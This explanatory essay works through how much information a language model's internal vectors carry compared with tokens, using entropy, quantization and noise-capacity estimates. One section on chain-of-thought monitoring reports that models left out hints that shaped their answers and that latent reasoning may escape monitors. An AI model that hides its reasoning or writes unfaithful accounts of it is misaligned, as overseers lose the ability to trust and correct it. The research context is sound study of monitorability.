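# How much information a language model's internal vectors carry compared with words

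## Vectors, tokens and what it means to compare them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens. Each token is one choice from a fixed vocabulary of words and pieces of words, which usually has 100,000 entries or more. Between reading and writing, the model computes with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, several thousand long in many current models. People who write about AI often say that one vector carries a thousand times more information than one token. *AI 2027*, a forecast of AI development told as a story and published in April 2025, says that a model that passed vectors instead of words from one step of its reasoning to the next would be "potentially transmitting over 1,000 times more information".

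*AI 2027* says that a vector potentially carries a thousand times more information than a token. Its arithmetic supports this if "carries" means only that the vector takes up a thousand times more memory than the number that identifies the token. Finding out whether the vector holds a thousand times more information about the problem at hand would require looking inside it. Even then, the extra information would change the answer only if the rest of the model could use it. The word "potentially" leaves both of these questions open.

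### One step of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes the cycle they go through, which looks like this for the prompt "The capital of France is".

The program splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The vectors then pass through the model's layers, and each layer computes a correction to every vector and adds it. The vector at each position is therefore a running total of its embedding and all the corrections so far, which researchers call the residual stream. Part of each correction comes from attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier positions. Attention uses vectors called keys and values, which each layer computes for every token and stores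 in the KV cache for use at later positions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a large matrix to get one score z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), turns these scores into positive probabilities that add up to 1. "Paris" might get 0.8, "a" 0.05, and tens of thousands of other tokens almost nothing each. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "Paris", it adds that token to the end of the text, feeds the token's embedding into the first layer, and repeats the process.

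The embedding of "Paris" is the same list of numbers whether the model gave the word a probability of 0.99 or 0.4. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of hidden reasoning in chess, locates the loss at the point where the model chooses a token and whatever else the final vector represented, such as several plausible next steps, disappears. The essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* counts two losses, one when the model compresses the vector into probabilities and another when it draws a token from them. The draw discards nearly all the information. The compression usually loses little, because a vocabulary of 100,000 yields 100,000 scores from a vector of a few thousand numbers, and with so many more equations than unknowns one could usually work back from the exact probabilities to the final vector.

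Sampling a token leaves the KV cache intact, so later positions can still use much of what the model computed at "is". But keys and values from layer 60 are available to later positions only at layer 60, not at layer 1. *AI 2027* explains that only tokens carry results from the late layers back to the early ones, so a calculation with more successive steps than the model has layers must pass through text. The thousandfold claim applies only to this route from late layers to early ones.

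### Where latent reasoning departs

Models that work on hard problems write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is the chain of thought, and every step of it goes through the draw. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, write the ordinary cycle as

y_{t+1} = Decode(Transform(x_t, S_t)),

where x_t is the current vector, S_t the stored context (in a standard transformer, the KV cache), Transform the pass through the layers and Decode the conversion into a token. Latent reasoning drops the decoding:

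z_{t+1} = Transform(z_t, S_t).

The vector that comes out of one step goes straight into the next, without the model picking a word. An informal name for this internal medium is "neuralese".

Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues built at Meta in 2024 from the small model GPT-2, feeds its final vector into the next position in place of a word's embedding. After a limited number of these steps, the model goes back to writing tokens.

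Looped transformers often go by the same name, but they work differently, running some of their layers several times before they produce a token. Quanta Magazine describes one from a University of Maryland team with eight layers, four of which form a block that can repeat. With 25 passes through the block, the computation is 104 layers deep. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, relays a report that OpenAI uses looping in part of its Astra model, and he uses the word "neuralese" for what passes around the loop. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains the reasoning behind this reply: a four-layer model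 that runs its two middle layers three times processes its data through eight layers, much as an eight-layer model would. Sebastian Raschka adds that reusing layers does not by itself remove the written chain of thought.

The difference between looping and Coconut is decisive for comparing vectors with tokens. The layers of every transformer already pass vectors to one another, and looping repeats this more times without increasing the capacity of any channel. Coconut replaces the token between one step and the next with a vector, which is latent reasoning in the strict sense.

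### Bits, entropy and mutual information

The bit is the usual unit for comparing two channels. Finding out which of two equally likely possibilities is true gives one bit of information. With four equally likely possibilities it gives two bits, and with n it gives log2 n bits.

When some outcomes are more likely than others, the likely ones carry less information. An outcome with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits, and the average over all outcomes is the entropy, H(X) = Σ p log2(1/p). Suppose the next operation in a calculation is addition with probability 1/2, subtraction with probability 1/4, and multiplication or division with probability 1/8 each. These outcomes carry 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits, slightly less than the 2 bits it would be if all four operations were equally likely.

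If we add a lamp that lights up only for addition, no uncertainty remains when it is on. When it is off, subtraction has a probability of 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each, which leaves 1.5 bits. The lamp is off half the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 bits. This average is the conditional entropy H(X|Y), the uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y, the lamp's state. The mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit.

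Suppose a 16-bit number replaces the lamp. Its first bit carries the same information the lamp did, and fair coin flips set the other fifteen. The number takes up 16 bits of memory and has 16 bits of entropy, but its mutual information with the operation is still 1 bit. Measuring a vector by its format, or by how much its contents vary, can overstate how much information it carries about a given subject by a similar margin.

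Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, apply these definitions to the two kinds of reasoning. Let x be the question and R an idealised variable for everything in the reasoning that bears on the task. A written chain C of N tokens from a vocabulary V obeys

I(R;C|x) ≤ H(C|x) ≤ N log2|V|.

For a latent chain, they suppose T steps of g vectors each, with d numbers per vector and at most B reliable bits per number. Rounded to that precision, the chain L̃ obeys

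I(R;L̃|x) ≤ H(L̃|x) ≤ T g d B.

The upper limit on how much information latent states can carry can be far higher than the limit for text, and Chen and colleagues take this to suggest that latent states can encode richer features. But a higher limit does not mean that latent states actually carry more information. Chen and colleagues also warn that latent states may also encode noise and spurious correlations.

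Because the formulas condition on the question x, they can rank the latent vectors below the text. In a system like Coconut, the vectors are computed from the question without random sampling. Anyone with the question and the model's weights could recompute them, so H(L̃|x) is zero, and so is the mutual information. The written chain is sampled, so it has positive entropy given the same question. Shannon's definitions assume a reader who can work out every consequence of what he already has, however much computation that takes. A reader with limited computing power can gain a lot from a half-finished calculation, even though it adds no information to the question in Shannon's sense. A useful measure therefore has to specify how much computing power the reader has.

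### Four quantities, one notebook

A notebook might have room for 100,000 words. A tester who fills it using a blunt pencil can read back 60,000 of them. In daily use, the notebook holds a twenty-word shopping list, and the person who takes it to the shop already knows half the words on the list.

| Quantity | In the notebook | In a model's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Storage ceiling | 100,000 words | The length of the vector times the bits per number |
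| Measured capacity | 60,000 words | The bits that an experiment managed to write in and read back |
| Information in ordinary use | 20 words | What the vector holds about the text or task while the model runs normally |
| Usable information | 10 words | What a specified reader can extract, such as the model's next layer |

The notebook carries 100,000, 60,000, 20 or 10 times more than a sticky note with one familiar word on it, depending on what "carries" means. All four ratios are correct, but quoting the largest when you mean the shopping list is a mistake, and checking the multiplication won't reveal it. The ratio in *AI 2027* belongs in the top row, as does the roughly 2,700-fold gap that Zhu and colleagues report.

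A reader cannot extract more information from a vector than it holds, and a vector cannot hold more than its numerical format allows. Measured capacity also stays below that ceiling, but it depends on how the information is written and read, so a better method might fit more. The measurement is therefore a lower bound on what a vector can hold, and it is only weak evidence of what a model stores there in ordinary use.

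How much usable information a vector carries depends on the method used to read it. Researchers often use a probe, a small program trained to recover some property from a model's vectors. Chen and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct written reasoning steps from latent vectors. They report that models whose vectors allowed better reconstruction also reasoned more accurately, which is evidence that the recoverable content matters to performance. Their test misses any information in the vectors that this decoder could not turn into text.

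### Why the comparison matters

AI companies read chains of thought to catch models that are about to do something they shouldn't. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several competing laboratories, called this opportunity "fragile". If vectors hold much that never reaches the text, the text may be misleading. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites studies in which a model's internal states indicated whether its answer would be correct before the relevant reasoning appeared in words. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning leaves out what influenced their answers, without examining their vectors, by adding hints to exam questions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where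 it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

More text doesn't always help the reader either. Exame also describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model looked for violations in another's records. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The record still contained the same information, so this particular model got less out of it. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

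A narrow channel also forces a model to write its reasoning down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a written chain, as does getting better at predicting text. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent, though they call their measures imperfect proxies. If they are right, written reasoning could become less useful for monitoring even if no company replaced tokens with vectors.

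A wider channel does not necessarily make a model more capable. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Latent Space* that most tokens in a written chain of reasoning only keep the text coherent, and that vectors can omit them. Luke Zettlemoyer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, cautioned in *Quanta Magazine* that continuous vectors also allow many unhelpful possibilities. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some tests and worse on elementary mathematics.

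Some public descriptions of language models make their internal computation sound like human thought. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude could "silently perform reasoning steps in its head". Asked for the colour of the fourth planet from the sun, Claude can answer "red" without writing "Mars", while numbers inside it correspond to Mars. The Free Press' *AI Isn't Human. Stop Talking About It Like It Is* objected that the phrase made the machine sound alive. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) said that Astra could make it harder to know what the model is "thinking". Conversions of vectors into human reading or speaking time, with totals such as fourteen thousand years, also make the computation sound like human thought, and the totals depend heavily on which row of the table is used.

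## Counting the bits in a token

To calculate the ratio of the information in a vector to the information in a token, we need a number of bits for the token. The easiest number to compute is the maximum. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 entries carries at most log2 100,000 = 16.6 bits. Meta's Llama 3 models have 128,256 entries, so their maximum is 17.0 bits. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives about 248,000 entries for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, so their maximum is 17.9 bits. Doubling a vocabulary adds only one bit, so the maximum hardly differs between models.

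A token reaches the ceiling only if every entry in the vocabulary is equally likely to come next, and such text would be a jumble of word fragments. In real text, the earlier words make almost every entry very unlikely. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.8 after "The capital of France is", it carries only log2(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits.

### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, measured how far the information in English text falls below the maximum possible. He used 27 symbols, the letters and the space, which gives a maximum of log2 27, or about 4.75 bits per symbol. He showed people the beginning of a passage, had them guess the next letter until they got it right, and recorded the number of guesses, which was usually 1. A second person who guessed in exactly the same way could rebuild the passage from the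 list of numbers, so the list contains all the information in the passage. That isn't much information, because most of the numbers are 1.

Shannon calculated bounds on the entropy from the frequencies of these numbers. Lufkin and colleagues put his estimate at 0.6 to 1.0 bits per letter, with about 100 letters of context. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) uses the round figure of 1 bit per letter, which implies that English is about 80% redundant.

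A person's guess shows which letter they think is most likely, but not how confident they are. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek recount in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) that later experimenters got tighter bounds by having people bet on the next letter. A language model makes both guessing and betting unnecessary because it assigns a probability to every possible token. Scheibner and colleagues replayed the guessing game with four models, and at 100 characters of context the results fell within Shannon's bounds.

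### From probabilities to bits

These probabilities can be used to compress text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) combines language models with arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s that turns a whole message into a single number between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, the string "AIXI", the model gives A a probability of 0.45 as the first letter, so the coder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. It then divides that interval among the possible next letters in proportion to their probabilities. The letter I has a probability of 0.6 and gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. Each further letter narrows the interval in the same way.

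The final width w is the product of all the symbols' probabilities, and writing down a point inside an interval of that width takes about log2(1/w) bits. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so a symbol with probability p adds log2(1/p) bits, and the whole message has at most two bits of overhead. A symbol to which the model gave a high probability barely narrows the interval and adds almost no bits.

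Delétang and colleagues tried this on a gigabyte of Wikipedia, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model from 2022, compressed the text to 8.3% of its size. The ordinary compression program gzip reached 32.3%, even with the advantage of working on the whole file at once. Since a byte has 8 bits, Chinchilla's result is 0.66 bits per byte of text. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (Lester, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives about four bytes as the typical length of a token. Those four bytes take 32 bits uncompressed, the token's ID number takes 16 or 17, and compression using Chinchilla's predictions takes about 2.7.

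This count leaves out the model, which the receiver needs to decode the text. With Chinchilla's parameters included, the compressed file would be 140 times larger than the original. The low figure therefore applies only when the receiver already has the model, as is the case when a model passes a token to its own next step.

Here is the sum for the sentence "The medicine does not work for children." The probabilities are illustrative, and each word counts as one token, as does the full stop.

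| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 |
| medicine | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| does | 1/64 | 6 |
| not | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| work | 1/8 | 3 |
| for | 1/8 | 3 |
| children | 1/16 | 4 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |
| Whole sentence | about 1 in 1.2 billion | 30.15 |

Eight tokens could carry at most 8 × 16.6 = 133 bits, which is 4.4 times what the sentence carries. The sentence carries 30 bits, or 3.8 per token, and "medicine" accounts for a third of the 30 bits.

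### Nats, perplexity, characters and words

The average of log2(1/p) over a long text is the cross-entropy of the text under that predictor. Zhong and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to measure it for 925 short stories from Reddit and got 2.56 nats per token. Nats use the natural logarithm instead of log2, so dividing by ln 2 converts this to about 3.69 bits per token.

| Unit | Value | Conversion |
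|---|---|---|
| Nats per token | 2.56 | as measured |
| Bits per token | 3.69 | nats divided by ln 2, which is 0.693 |
| Perplexity | 12.9 | e to the power of the nats, or 2 to the power of the bits |
| Bits per character | 0.92 | bits per token divided by 4.03 characters per token |
| Bits per word | 4.9 | bits per token times 4/3, at three words to every four tokens |

Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty. Llama's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 13 such options, out of a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The figure of 4.03 characters per token comes from Scheibner and colleagues, who measured it on other narrative texts with a smaller Llama 3 model. The ratio of words to tokens is a rule of thumb for English. The result of 0.92 bits per character lies within the range Shannon estimated by having people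 guess letters.

Bits per character are safer than bits per token for comparing models, because a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces raises the bits per token even if the text and the quality of the predictions stay the same. Token length varies even more between documents than between tokenizers. Lufkin and colleagues found between 2.4 and 5.5 bytes per token across documents, whereas the Llama and Qwen tokenizers differed by only 0.1 to 0.2 bytes per token on the same collection.

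### The predictor and the context

Cross-entropy depends on the predictor. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. If a predictor wrongly gives heads a probability of 0.9, each head contributes 0.15 bits and each tail 3.32, so the cross-entropy is 1.74 bits per toss. The extra 0.74 bits come from the predictor's error. Every language model has some error of this kind, so its cross-entropy is an upper bound on the true entropy of the text. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues call their figure model-dependent.

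The number of bits also depends on what the predictor has already read. If the sentence about the medicine followed "Doctors gave the medicine to adults and children", the probability of "medicine" might rise to 1/4 and that of "children" to 1/2. The same eight tokens would then carry 19 bits instead of 30.

Lufkin and colleagues measured this effect on old books and scientific documents. As they increased the preceding text given to four models from sixteen tokens to about 100 kilobytes, the models' uncertainty fell by 1.3 to 1.5 bits per token. Each doubling of the context helped about a fifth less than the one before, but uncertainty was still falling at the longest contexts. Scheibner and colleagues also found it still falling at 10,000 characters on ordinary web text. Nobody knows where the decline ends, but Wolfgang Hilberg, who reinterpreted Shannon's data in 1990, argued that the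 entropy per letter could fall to zero in an endless text.

The number of bits per token also depends on the kind of text. Zhong and colleagues found lower values for children's stories than for the Reddit fiction, and higher values for modern poetry. So 3.7 bits per token is a reasonable figure for stories of up to about 2,500 tokens under a good model, but not for a long technical report.

### Tokens in written reasoning

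The relevant tokens for latent reasoning are those in a chain of thought, which are much more predictable than fiction. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens about problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy of the model's prediction at every position. The entropy was below 0.01 at just over half of the positions and above 0.672 at only 20%. If these values are in nats, as is usual in machine learning, the thresholds are 0.014 and 0.97 bits.

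Most of the near-certain tokens were word endings and pieces of code or formulas. The uncertain ones included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", words where the reasoning can change direction. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar imbalance, with the 60% of tokens that have the lowest entropy adding almost nothing to the total.

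In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) had the model QwQ-32B score 10,000 of its own reasoning traces, 115 million tokens in all. Outside stock phrases such as "let us verify", the entropy averaged 1.27 bits per token, out of a possible 17.2 for the model's vocabulary of 151,669 tokens. In stock phrases of sixteen tokens or more, the tokens after the first averaged 79% less, or about 0.27 bits. These figures are low partly because the model was scoring its own writing, so wrong probabilities added little or nothing to them. Another model would probably average more bits per token on the same text.

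The few uncertain tokens steer the reasoning. When Wang and colleagues made the model choose tokens less randomly, accuracy suffered far more if they did so at the uncertain positions than at the others. They also trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and let only the most uncertain 20% of tokens influence the updates. The 8B model did about as well as when all tokens counted, and the 14B and 32B models did better.

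It is harder to know what the uncertainty is about. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, point out that a model that writes "Wait, let me reconsider: the total is 12" has decided whether to use a connective, which one, and what the total is. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a connective or go straight to the number, has four equally likely connectives to choose from, and is certain of the number. The choice of whether to use a connective contributes 1 bit, and the choice of which one contributes an average of 1 bit (2 bits half the time). The entropy is therefore 2 bits, none of them about the number. A position with four equally likely numbers and no chance of a connective also has an entropy of 2 bits.

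Papamichalis and Ruane found that connectives and formatting accounted for 26 to 41% of the most uncertain positions in models with mathematical training and in models that learned to reason from a larger model's output. These words still carry information about what follows. In one reasoning model, the choice of connective shared 0.81 nats (1.2 bits) of information with the next content word. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus in the literature on whether high entropy marks a real fork in the reasoning or just uncertainty in the model.

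### Surprise and meaning

In the sentence about the medicine, "not" accounts for 0.15 of the 30 bits, although removing it would reverse the meaning. It carries so few bits because almost any reader expects it after "The medicine does". Readers could already infer much of the bad news from "does", which accounts for 6 bits, since a writer with good news would more likely have written "works". The bits measure how unexpected a word is at the point where it appears, which can be very different from how much the sentence depends on it.

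By contrast, twenty letters drawn at random carry 20 × log2 26 = 94 bits, three times as many as the sentence, but contain no message. No compressor can shrink such data. Delétang and colleagues found that random bytes stayed at 100% of their size with gzip and grew slightly with Chinchilla. Lester and colleagues note that text from a perfect compressor would also be indistinguishable from random noise, because every predictable pattern would be gone. Text with a high number of bits per symbol may therefore contain a very dense message or no message.

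Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his measure of information. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages, because a communication system has to work for whichever one the sender picks. His measure does not depend on what a message is about or whether it is true, and it gives a trivial detail the same weight as a vital one if both were equally unexpected.

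This difference shows up in a test by Papamichalis and Ruane. They shortened written reasoning by keeping only the tokens that scored highest on measures such as surprise, then had the model answer the question using the shortened text. Between a quarter and a half of the resulting accuracy came from places where the reasoning had already stated the answer. Once they removed those places, choosing tokens by any of the scores worked no better than keeping a random unbroken stretch of the text.

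### What the choice does to the ratio

Suppose a vector has room for 16,600 bits, exactly 1,000 times the 16.6-bit ceiling for a token. Using a different figure for the token would change that ratio, even though the vector stays the same.

| Figure for one token | Bits | Vector-to-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for a vocabulary of 100,000 | 16.6 | 1,000 |
| Fiction under Llama-3.3-70B (Zhong and colleagues) | 3.7 | about 4,500 |
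| Wikipedia under Chinchilla 70B (Delétang and colleagues) | 2.7 | about 6,200 |
| QwQ-32B's own reasoning, outside stock phrases (Zhao and colleagues) | 1.27 | about 13,000 |

Measuring a token by the cross-entropy of ordinary prose (3.7 bits) instead of its ceiling (16.6 bits) multiplies the ratio by four or five, and using the reasoning figure (1.27 bits) multiplies it by thirteen. But these larger ratios compare the most a vector can store with what a token carries in ordinary use. This favours the vector, whose contents may be just as redundant as text. A vector's storage ceiling should be compared with the token's ceiling, and the two lower token figures with what a vector holds while the model is running normally.

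## Computing the ceiling from a vector's size and precision

The usual estimate of the ratio needs three numbers: the length of the vector (d), the bits that the computer uses for each of its entries (b) and the size of the vocabulary (V). The vector's storage ceiling is d × b bits. Dividing it by the ceiling for one token gives

ratio = d × b / log2 V.

*AI 2027* describes this calculation in words. A token's 16.6 bits are about the size of one number in FP16, a common 16-bit format, so the ratio roughly equals the vector's length. The ratio passes 1,000 once the vector has 1,039 entries. The scenario's vectors have several thousand entries, so "over 1,000 times" is a low estimate by its own figures.

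Zhu and colleagues take a vector of 2,560 FP16 numbers, which occupies 2,560 × 16 = 40,960 bits, and divide by about 15 bits per token to get a ratio of roughly 2,700. Fifteen bits correspond to a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, but a vocabulary of 100,000 would lower the ratio only to about 2,470.

The number format matters much more. Converting the same vector from FP16 to a 32-bit format doubles its storage ceiling to 81,920 bits and raises the ratio to about 5,500, but the added bits carry no new information.

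### Three values per direction

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) arrives at much lower ratios because it ignores the number format. In its system, LatentMAS, several language models work on one problem and pass each other internal vectors instead of text. One of the paper's theorems concerns how many tokens are needed to express a series of m latent vectors without loss.

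The theorem assumes a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of its vectors. Zou and colleagues assume that there are exactly d independent directions and that each has a coefficient of 1, 0 or −1. A coefficient of 0 means the concept is absent, while 1 and −1 mean it is present positively or negatively.

The rest of the proof is counting. With three options for each of d directions, there are 3^d possible vectors and 3^(dm) possible series of m vectors. A text of m′ tokens can take V^m′ forms. If every series is to have a text of its own, V^m′ must be at least 3^(dm), which means that

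m′ ≥ d × m × log2 3 / log2 V.

Since log2 3 is 1.58, this is the standard formula with 1.58 bits per number in place of 16. Zou and colleagues calculate it for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Source | Numbers in the vector | Bits per number | Bits per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | several thousand | 16 | 16.6 | over 1,000 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2,560 | 16 | about 15 | about 2,700 |
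| Zou and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 1.58 | 17.2 | 235.7 |
| Zou and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 1.58 | 17.2 | 377.1 |
| Zou and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 1.58 | 17.2 | 471.4 |

The vectors in the second and third rows are the same length, but their ratios differ by a factor of almost twelve. Nearly all of that difference comes from the bits per number.

The figure of 1.58 is assumed, not measured. With five possible values per direction instead of three, the ratio for Qwen3-4B would be 345. The theorem also requires texts for all 3^d vectors, including any the model never produces. If a model produced only a thousand different vectors, a single token would be enough to identify each one.

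Chen and colleagues cite this work as showing "exponentially higher information transmission rates than discrete tokens". The number of possible vectors grows exponentially with d, but the number of bits is the logarithm of that number, so doubling the vector's length only doubles the ratio. The ratio also doesn't predict how much text a system saves. In tests by Zou and colleagues, passing vectors cut output tokens by 70.8 to 83.7%, a factor of about 3.4 to 6.1.

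LatentMAS passes on the KV cache from every layer, which contains far more numbers than the single vector in the theorem. Applying the storage formula to the cache would give a much larger ratio, but the cache holds no information beyond the model's input and latent vectors, because the model computes every key and value from them.

### Reliable bits

For a single vector, the bound from Chen and colleagues is d × B bits, where d is the number of entries and B is the number of reliable bits per entry. They don't give B a value, so their bound alone doesn't yield a ratio. For a vector of 4,096 entries and a vocabulary of 100,000, B must be at least 4.06 for the thousandfold claim to hold.

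B is probably well below 16. FP16 uses one bit for the sign, five for the order of magnitude and ten for the digits, so it can represent numbers as large as 65,504 and smaller than a ten-thousandth. If most entries of a vector lie between 0.1 and 10, most of the available orders of magnitude go unused. The last few digits may also have no effect on the model's later computation.

Shannon's 1948 theory includes a formula for this situation. Suppose that a sender transmits a number, and random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution shifts it before it arrives. Let S be the average square of the numbers sent, measured around their mean, and N the average square of the noise. The most information that one number can carry is

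C = ½ log2(1 + S/N) bits.

The received numbers spread over a range proportional to √(S + N), and the noise blurs each one over a width proportional to √N. About √(1 + S/N) distinguishable levels fit into the range, and the logarithm of that count is C. If the signal is four times as strong as the noise, there are √5 ≈ 2.24 levels, slightly more than the two needed to convey the number's sign.

For a vector of 4,096 entries, the formula relates the thousandfold claim to how much noise can be tolerated. The second column gives the noise vector's length as a share of the original vector's length, for vectors that average to zero.

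| Reliable bits per number | Noise | Bits in the vector | Ratio to a 16.6-bit token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0015% | 65,536 | 3,946 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 32,768 | 1,973 |
| 4 | 6% | 16,384 | 986 |
| 2 | 26% | 8,192 | 493 |
| 1.16 | 50% | 4,755 | 286 |

At a ratio of 1,000, the reader can therefore tolerate a shift of at most about 6% of the vector's length. If the reader still gets the same message after larger random shifts, the message contains fewer bits.

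Researchers add this noise to test how finely the reader distinguishes one vector from another. The only noise in a running model's vectors is tiny rounding errors. The test can mislead, because a network's output may stay the same when a vector shifts in almost any direction but change a lot after a small shift in a few directions.

### A noise test on sentence vectors

An informal test of SONAR provides a value for the formula. *SONAR* (2023) introduced this system, which turns a sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers and can turn the vector back into text. A user added Gaussian noise to SONAR vectors and found that decoding began to break once the noise reached about half the vector's original length.

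Noise with half the signal's length has a quarter of its power, so S/N is 4. The formula gives ½ log2 5 = 1.16 bits per number, or about 1,190 bits for the whole vector, which is 72 times the ceiling for a token. For the same vector, the storage formula gives 1,024 × 16 = 16,384 bits, or 986 times the token ceiling.

The user also reported that decoding broke when the cosine similarity between the original and the noisy vector fell below about 0.9. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Random noise in 1,024 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the original vector, so noise at half the original's length should give a similarity of 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89, which agrees with the reported threshold.

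The formula uses the length of the whole noise vector, which is easily confused with the noise in each entry. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) perturbed the difference between two SONAR vectors with noise whose standard deviation was about 0.001 per entry. SONAR vectors have 1,024 entries, so the length of the noise vectors was √1,024, or 32, times that figure, about 0.032. Using the per-entry figure instead would make S/N about a thousand times too large.

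The estimate of 1,190 bits is rough. The user hadn't tested thoroughly and said that the breaking point depended a lot on the text. "Breaking" is also hard to define. Even without noise, SONAR may return "calculate" for "compute", so a decoding can count as successful without reproducing the exact words.

A decoder trained on noisy input may have no clear breaking point. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trained one to reconstruct text from vectors with noise added for privacy. The vectors came from a different text encoder, GTR-base, and the training noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry. Results were scored with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how many short word sequences match the original. The score stayed above 0.4377 for noise between 0.005 and 0.018 and fell to 0.3966 at 0.02. Such a decoder recovers part of the text over a wide range of noise, and the formula gives a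 different answer for each noise level.

The formula also assumes that the whole length of the vector is signal, but any part that is the same for every sentence carries no information. If half of the squared length came from a shared average vector, S/N would be 2 instead of 4, and the estimate would fall to about 810 bits. It would fall further if the sentences' vectors varied much more in some directions than in others.

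Shannon's formula gives the most information that any code could send through the noise. If SONAR's decoder reliably recovers a message at that noise level, the message has at most 1,190 bits, and it may have far fewer. The noise-free vector could contain finer details that the noise wiped out. SONAR's designers also trained its vectors for decoding, so the figure of 1.16 bits per number may not apply to a language model's residual stream.

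### Rounding to four bits

Engineers save memory by quantizing language models, or rounding their numbers to a coarser format. Checking whether a quantized model still performs well directly tests how much precision the model needs. At 4 bits, each number can take only 16 values. Recent methods run large language models with 4-bit activations and KV caches and lose little accuracy, and some store keys and values at about 2 bits.

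If a model gives nearly the same outputs after the rounding, then 4 bits per number are enough to hold what its later layers use from those vectors. A vector of 4,096 entries would then need at most 16,384 bits, which is 986 times the ceiling for a token. Rounding alone therefore lowers the ratio for a vector of this size from almost 4,000 to about the figure in *AI 2027*.

Even 4 bits per number is an upper limit. If the entries follow a bell curve and the 16 levels are evenly spaced across three standard deviations on either side, the middle levels occur much more often than the outer ones, and the entropy is about 3.5 bits. Other details increase the storage needed. Groups of numbers usually share a scale factor, and a 16-bit factor for every 32 numbers adds half a bit to each. A few entries also tend to be far larger than the rest, so some methods keep them at higher precision.

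Many methods also round only the copies of a vector that go into a layer's matrix multiplications and leave the residual stream at 16 bits. Small corrections can then build up in the residual stream, even though each layer reads only a coarse copy. Results from such methods therefore put a limit only on how much information one layer reads at a time, and all the later layers together could extract more.

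### Effective dimension

All these estimates multiply the bits per entry by the number of entries in the vector, as if each entry varied independently. In practice the entries vary together. If one entry is always twice another, for example, reading both gives no more information than reading one.

The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², is a common way to count the independent directions. Each λ is the variance along one of the vectors' principal axes, which are perpendicular directions chosen in order so that each accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. The ratio equals d if all the variances are the same and 1 if a single direction has all the variance.

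If a 1,024-dimensional vector has the signal and noise from the SONAR test, but 100 directions account for 90% of the variance, its participation ratio is 123. In each of those 100 directions the signal is 37 times the noise, which gives 2.62 bits each and 262 bits in total. The other 924 directions carry only 0.26 bits each, but together they add 245 bits. The whole vector carries about 507 bits, less than half of the 1,190 it would carry if the same variance were spread evenly.

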